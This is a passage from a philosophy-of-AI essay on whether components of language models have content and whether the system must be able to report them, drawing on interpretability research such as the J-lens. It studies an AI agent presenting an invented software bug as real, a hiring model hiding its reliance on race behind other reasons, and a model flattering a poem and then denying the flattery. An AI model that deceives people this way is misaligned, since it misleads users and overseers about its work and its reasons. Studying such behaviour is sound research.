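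The length of a line of text is an even closer parallel. When a model continues a passage whose lines are all about the same length, it has to track how many characters it has written to know when to start a new line. Sonnet 4.5 did this well, but the J-lens showed no numbers during the task. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not change where the model broke the line. But when the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the model answered "46". The same swap then changed its answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed "F" to "S".

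The model thus used the count without accessing it, but could access it when a question required it to. Even then, the original state may not have become reportable, because the model may have used it to produce a second state that it could report. The same may happen when a person finally sees the direction of a crowded grating.

In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token across a range of layers. They spared directions for words the model was about to say, so that the removal would disrupt its reasoning and not just its output. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage. But its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero with the most extensive removal. Its accuracy on mathematical problems fell much less if it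 wrote out its working, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own text.

The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. Most of what lay outside it concerned low-level information such as syntax. However, the model may still be able to report some states outside the J-space. The J-lens has directions only for single tokens, so it may miss a concept that takes several words to express. It also finds little in the first third of the layers, either because they contain nothing the model could put into words or because the lens works badly there.

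### Reports of experience

Gurnee and colleagues also removed J-lens directions while models described their own stream of consciousness. The models still wrote fluently, but in a more detached and mechanical way. The same thing happened when they described a person waiting by the phone for news she dreads. The removal seems to have damaged a general ability to write about experience, which a model could have learned from novels. So even self-descriptions that depend on the J-space may be learned rather than based on the model's own states.

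Yet a learned description need not be false, because training a model to say something can also change the states that guide its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted records of Haiku 4.5 at work and trained the model to respond with a reflection on its ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions. In situations where an AI agent had invented a software bug, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the bug as real. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more prominent in its J-space, and removing these and similar words raised the score to 0.22. Only an intervention could have shown that what the model had learned to say when questioned was connected with how it behaved when nobody questioned it.

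### Is the J-space a global workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with the global workspace that some neuroscientists attribute to the brain. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes work separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that holds little at a time and that all of them can use.

They found several signs of such a structure besides the J-space's role in report and reasoning:

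- It does its work in a band of layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network.
- Its capacity is limited. About 25 directions are active at once, but when the model reads a list of unrelated words, only around six of them are present at any point.
- Later parts of the network are unusually sensitive to it. In the middle layers, the next layer amplifies J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones.
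- Certain components copy its contents from one token to another. When the researchers disabled these, the model's reports of injected concepts fell from 54% of trials to 9%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen components did not reduce them.
- When the input was an artificial mixture of two country names, early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, while later layers settled on one country.

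Other parts of the theory have no clear counterpart in the model. Gurnee and colleagues did not find separate specialised modules. According to the theory, feedback loops sustain the workspace in the brain, but the model has no such loops within a single pass through its layers.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, welcome the comparison in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), written at Anthropic's invitation. They suspect that the addition case reflects the same division between accessible and inaccessible processing, but say that this isn't yet well documented. They also point out that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour, so language models are not alone in giving inaccurate accounts of their own processing.

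Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, are more cautious. They distinguish a set of accessible states from a unified stream of them, and both from a workspace that connects specialised modules. They think there is strong evidence for the set but not yet for the stream. The J-lens selects states for their effect on what the model says, so the states it finds may all be influential but work in different ways. States useful for arithmetic and states useful for fiction could both appear in the J-space even if they were largely unrelated.

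Neel Nanda, who also worked on the Othello network, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a non-Anthropic model. But for some of the questions he examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, as expected if the two directions overlapped. He accepts that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but expects the J-lens to miss some of its contents and to show some things that aren't there. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model.

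This evidence doesn't settle whether the models are conscious of these states, as distinct from being able to report them and reason with them. Dehaene and Naccache think that being conscious of information just is having it available throughout the system in the right way, so on their view the evidence bears directly on the question. Butlin and colleagues reply that a global workspace might be enough for experience in a brain but not in a computer, for example if experience requires living cells. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

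## Should an accessibility requirement govern attributions of content to AI components?

An accessibility requirement probably shouldn't govern attributions of content that concern only a component. A component can carry information that influences later processing, and can be wrong, whether or not the system can report that information. Access matters more for claims that a whole AI system believes something, knows it or is being honest about it.

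Both claims depend on who or what would have the access. For a zero-crossing, that was clearly the perceiver, but for a component of a language model there is no obvious candidate.

### Who would need the access?

Wu argues that a claim about a capacity should name its bearer, along with the time, inputs and resources it assumes. For example, a network in training can learn things that it may be unable to learn once training has stopped. The claim "the model can report this state" needs similar care, because "the model" could mean the trained network, the model at work in one conversation, or the character it presents, and there may be no subject at all.

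If the subject is the trained network, the fixed set of weights that all conversations share, then a state is reportable when some prompt would lead to a correct report of it. There are so many possible prompts that researchers could hardly ever show that a state fails this test. The requirement would exclude very little in a language model, but it would exclude everything in Othello-GPT, which can only output moves.

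The model in one conversation is easier to test. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason to distinguish it from the network. He thinks a neural network would hold inactive attitudes, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, in its weights and active ones in its activations. But if the subject is the model in one conversation, whether it has a given content may depend on what the user asks. A model counting the characters in a line may be able to report the count only after someone asks, although the count guided its line breaks all along.

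A character that a model plays is an even less suitable subject. Suppose a user asks a model to play a doctor in 1650 who has never heard of bacteria, then describes a patient with an infected wound. A state that registers bacterial infection might still influence which symptoms the doctor asks about. The doctor can't report this state, but the model may be able to as soon as the user ends the game. It would be odd for the state to gain content just because the user ended the game.

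It may also be unclear which character to test. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes a language model as maintaining a distribution over possible characters instead of playing a single well-defined role. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes a game in which Roberta plays a queen opposite Callum. We could predict much of what happens by attributing minds to the characters as well as the players. But if Roberta does something grossly out of character and Callum stops the game to object, we can explain this better by attributing minds only to the players, which is a reason to treat the queen's thoughts as part of Roberta's. The doctor's thoughts might likewise belong to the model in the conversation, but Roberta clearly has a mind outside the game, and whether the model has one is disputed.

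If there is no subject, everything depends on how we formulate the requirement. Let *C*(*x*) mean that component *x* has content, *S*(*s*, *x*) that *s* is its subject, and *A*(*s*, *x*) that *s* can access it. The requirement could be either of these:

$$C(x) \rightarrow \exists s\,[S(s,x) \wedge A(s,x)] \qquad\qquad C(x) \rightarrow \forall s\,[S(s,x) \rightarrow A(s,x)]$$

The formula on the left requires a subject with access, so nothing in a system without a subject has content. Under the formula on the right, any subject that exists must have access, so a system without one meets the requirement automatically. Either way, the requirement doesn't distinguish between the components of such a system, and an edge detector in an image-recognition network is treated the same as a unit that does nothing useful.

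| Requirement | Trained network | Model in one conversation | Character | No subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report access | Almost any state may pass under some prompt | Testable, but may change with the questions | Changes with the role | Excludes all content or does not apply |
| Reasoning access | Testable across many tasks | Testable by swapping one state for another | Changes with the role | Excludes all content or does not apply |
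| Possible consciousness (Searle) | No agreed test | No agreed test | May be only part of the fiction | Excludes all content |
| A subject for whom the world is a certain way (McDowell) | Fixed weights do not live anywhere | Arguable if the model acts in some environment | The character's world may be fictional | Leaves only as-if content |

### The case for a requirement

An accessibility requirement might prevent people from attributing content too readily. The permissive mappings that Geiger and colleagues discuss, for example, could let us attribute far too many representations to a network. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, consider a similar worry about climate models. A climate model may have no variable for jet streams, even though a suitable classifier could find them in its overall dynamics. We wouldn't say that the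 model understands jet streams. A report test gives the right result here, since the climate model can't report anything.

But other tests can do this too, without involving report. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish Othello-GPT from the climate model because linear probes can read its board state and changing that state changes its moves. They also found that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together when plotted in two dimensions. This finding is weaker evidence, because they did not test whether the network uses the arrangement, and Li and colleagues had found a fainter version of it even in random projections of the moves.

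A report test can also be too easy to pass. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Requiring a report would do little to help someone who finds this too generous, since many thermostats display the temperature. She would have to require that a *subject* make the report, and the thermostat would then fail because it is not a subject.

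A better argument is that the requirement distinguishes what a part encodes from what a system believes. Chalmers points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active in a model that is representing "Don't kill humans". Even if we know the whole proposition, we may not know the attitude. A model might represent that banks often deny loans to a certain group because it believes this, or because it has this as a goal. So finding an active *kill* feature falls far short of showing that a model wants to kill anyone.

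However, an accessibility requirement on content would not fill this gap. A model could correctly report that *kill* and *humans* are active, and we would still not know how the two concepts combine or what attitude the model has toward the result. To find out, we would have to examine how the model uses the concepts.

Some philosophers, including McDowell, think there is no content without a subject. The bank in Cappelen and Dever's story takes a similar position when it tells Lucie that only SmartCredit as a whole means anything. We make meaningful words out of meaningless letters, so Lucie's doubt that meaningless calculations could add up to an assessment of her credit is not decisive. McDowell's position and the bank's both differ from an accessibility requirement because they deny content to every part of a network, whatever the network can report. If McDowell is right, we should ask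 whether a language model is a subject at all, and testing what it can report about individual components won't tell us which of them have content.

### What a report test would miss

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model used to interview job candidates and recommend whom to hire could rely on a candidate's race while giving different reasons for its recommendation. An investigator would look for a state that registers race and check whether changing that state changes the recommendation. If a state had to be available for report to have content, this one would represent race in a model that could report using race, but would represent nothing in a model that could not, which is the case where the investigator most needs to look inside.

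If the state registered the wrong race for a candidate and the model treated him accordingly, she would want to say that the state is wrong about him. She couldn't say this if she avoided the word "represents" and said only that the state correlates with race and influences the recommendation, because a correlation can't be wrong about anyone.

The reasoning a model writes before it answers can't replace this investigation. Chalmers notes that this reasoning is often wrong about why the model gave its answer and probably leaves out much of what influenced it.

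Attributions of content also support predictions that don't depend on reports. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge was present, so it was not simply a feature for bridges or landmarks. When researchers fixed it at ten times its usual maximum and asked about the model's physical form, the model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The feature caused this false claim about the model, but the claim was not a report of the feature. Someone who took the feature to represent the bridge could still have predicted that the model would start talking about the bridge.

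Chalmers thinks that explanations in terms of a network's weights and activations will often predict its behaviour better than explanations in terms of content. But explanations of the first kind may be too complicated for people to understand, and they may miss generalisations. For example, a French sentence and a photograph can both be about the bridge, even though they have very little in common as inputs.

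### Training in place of evolution

Bermúdez's conditions for content don't refer to evolution or access, so his argument also applies to a trained network if the network's behaviour needs the same kind of explanation as an animal's. But the conditions don't specify what makes a state wrong. Evolution could settle this for an animal by giving the state a function, which raises the question of whether training can do the same for a network.

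Beckmann and Queloz report an argument by Coelho Mollo and Millière that a network's internal states can be in error because training is a form of selection. A network learns to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if this helps it to predict text. A state whose function is to represent the Golden Gate Bridge is then in error when the Brooklyn Bridge activates it.

Training repeatedly adjusts one network to reduce its errors, whereas evolution preserves some variants in a population and eliminates others. In this respect, training is more like learning than evolution. This difference matters less than it may seem because, as Chalmers notes, teleological theories can appeal to the environment in which a system learned as well as the one in which its ancestors evolved.

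A more serious difficulty is that a trained network has many effects that training did not select for. Networks appear to store more features than they have units, which they can do by using directions that are not quite at right angles. For example, suppose that features A and B have the directions

$$a = (1,\ 0), \qquad b = (0.1,\ 0.995).$$

An input that contains only A might produce the activation 5*a* = (5, 0). Its projection onto *b* is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so B looks slightly active although nothing in the input corresponds to it. If B's function is to register the Brooklyn Bridge, whether the 0.5 is an error depends on how later units use it. If they ignore anything below 1, the 0.5 makes no difference, and it seems wrong to call it an error. If they treat 0.5 as a weak sign of the bridge, it is an error. So to determine which states are wrong, we need to know how the rest of the network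 uses them as well as how it was trained, and neither the use nor the training requires the network to report anything.

The order of training also counts against a report requirement. As Herrmann and Levinstein explain, developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it to converse in ways that people like. Suppose a feature forms during the initial training and keeps the same causes and effects afterwards, except that the model can now report it. A report requirement implies that the feature began to represent something only when the model could report it, even though it was already helping the model predict text. This is as implausible as saying that early vision had no content until people learned to talk about what they saw.

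Bermúdez's requirement that representations interact with motivations is harder to apply to AI components. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein thought it was unclear whether language models had preferences, partly because the models only produced text and did not plan far ahead. Models that carry out long tasks with software now give us much more behaviour to interpret. Chalmers thinks that AI systems can have goals in a sense that doesn't require a mind, but a thermostat also has a goal in this sense. Bermúdez requires motivations that explain why the same representation can lead to different actions.

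Some language models may meet this stricter condition. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a system that wants to deceive needs true beliefs as much as one that wants to inform. Suppose a model represents the prices of several flights. It recommends the cheapest when instructed to help a traveller save money, and an expensive one when instructed to maximise the airline's profit. If intervening on the represented prices changed both recommendations in the appropriate way, this would be good evidence that the representation interacts with something that plays the role of a motivation.

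### A compromise by level

One could attribute content to a component if later processing uses it and it can be wrong, but require access before saying that the whole system believes or knows something or is being honest. This resembles Stich's view of humans, on which access is a mark of belief but inaccessible states can still represent.

Wu's account supports the separation, because it distinguishes what a representation allows a system to do from other capacities that people might assume come with it. For example, devices that may or may not have a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge come in 16 combinations. A system that receives the definition "has a trigger and a charge" may classify all 16 correctly. If we understand how it does this, we can credit it with classifications we have never tested. But we would need separate support for each further ability, such as working out the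 definition from labelled examples, choosing useful examples to ask about, or remembering the definition the next day.

The ability to report a representation seems to be another such capacity. Suppose we make two copies of Othello-GPT and connect one to a device that prints its board state. The copies predict the same moves, make the same mistakes and respond in the same way when we change a square. Only one can report the board, but it is hard to believe that the device gives that copy's board state a content the other's lacks.

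Belief is more demanding. With people, we can encourage accurate reports by paying for them. Suppose we ask someone for her probability *x* that it will rain, and promise her 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it rains and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. If she really thinks the probability is 0.7, the payment she expects is

$$0.7\,[1-(1-x)^2] + 0.3\,(1-x^2).$$

This comes to 79 cents if she answers 0.7, but only 70 cents if she answers 1, and no answer does better than 0.7. A language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false. They propose four standards that such a state should meet, at least to some degree, to count as belief-like:

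- Accuracy requires that the marks are mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence requires that they fit together. "Paris is not in France" should get the opposite mark from "Paris is in France", and rephrasing a sentence should make no difference.
- Uniformity requires that we can read the marks in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
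- Use requires that the model relies on the marks as beliefs. If we alter its state so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it might recommend taking a newspaper into the rain.

None of these standards requires the model to report its beliefs. Together, coherence, uniformity and use require something like Stich's inferential integration, which is a kind of reasoning access. Reasoning access seems a better condition on belief than report access, because a company could train a model never to discuss a subject and the model might still rely on beliefs about it in other tasks.

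Herrmann and Levinstein admit that their standards are partly pragmatic. They require accuracy, for example, because it is easier to test than whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its training. But a model deliberately trained on falsehoods might believe them and so fail the accuracy requirement. They allow that a standard of reasonableness might suit such a model better.

However, the standards exclude some tempting attributions. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model believed a sentence. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the set included negated sentences. The probes were apparently detecting something that merely correlated with truth in the original examples.

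Chalmers describes a similar problem with attempts to edit a model's beliefs. Researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it did not name the Eiffel Tower when given "Rome has a tower called" to complete. Someone who believed the tower was in Rome would normally make both connections. The altered state guides some of the model's answers, so it may well have content, but it is too poorly integrated to be a clear case of belief.

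Chalmers thinks there are several notions of belief, and that disputes over which of them should be called "belief" are partly verbal. Even if he is right, access still makes a practical difference to honesty. Instructing a model to be honest won't make it disclose information it can't use when it answers questions.

It is less clear whether knowledge and understanding require access. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a small network that learned to add numbers modulo 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. The network first memorised its training examples, then developed a method that treats each number as a rotation, with 113 steps to a full turn, and began to get almost all other sums right. They count this as "principled understanding", although the network outputs only numbers and can't state the principle. A supporter of the compromise could say that the network's circuit embodies the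 principle but the network does not know it. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that understanding a principle consists in handling new cases, as a native speaker does without being able to state the rules of grammar. The compromise is therefore most convincing for honesty, plausible for belief if access means reasoning access, and doubtful for understanding.

### A feature for flattery

Researchers also found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that this doesn't show the feature is a concept of sycophancy, because someone can flatter people without having that concept. He thinks sycophancy is more like a character trait or a disposition to behave in a certain way.

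Suppose a user shows a model a weak poem, a feature of this kind becomes active, and the model calls the poem wonderful. The user asks whether this is flattery, and the model says no. When researchers suppress the feature, the model gives a franker opinion.

This would show that the feature causes flattery, but not that it represents anything. A glass of wine can make someone more generous about a poem without representing the poem or its author. Researchers could then keep the poem the same and change what the user wants. Suppose the feature is usually active for users who hope for praise and inactive for users who want criticism. Occasionally it is active for a user who wants criticism, and suppressing it then makes the model give that criticism. The feature would carry information about the user's wishes that the model uses, and it could be wrong about them. A plausible content would be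 *this user hopes for praise*, which is not what the label "sycophancy" suggests.

| View | Does the feature represent that the user hopes for praise? | Does the model believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Report requirement on content | No, if the model cannot report it | No |
| Harding's criteria | Yes | Not settled |
| Chalmers | Yes, in a sense that requires no mind | Depends on the notion of belief |
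| Beckmann and Queloz | Yes, if it is also specific to such users | Not settled |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Not their question | Only if the model marks it as true in a way that meets their standards |
| Wu | Depends on the theory of content | Needs further support |
| McDowell | Only as-if | Only if the model is a subject |

The report requirement is the least useful for assessing the feature because it doesn't distinguish a feature that tracks users' wishes, sometimes wrongly, from one that only pushes the model towards praise. Developers would want to know the difference because they might improve a feature that misjudges what users want, but would have good reason to remove one that produces praise regardless of what users want.

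Access does matter for whether the model lied when it denied flattering the user. If, when it answered her question, it could use the information about her wishes and about their effect on its reply, its denial was dishonest. If the information influenced only how it described the poem, the denial was false but not a lie, and instructing the model to be honest would not have changed it. To help determine whether the praise itself was insincere, researchers could ask the model to rank the poem among several others with no author present. If it consistently ranked the poem last, and the same assessment was available when it called the poem wonderful, the praise was insincere too.
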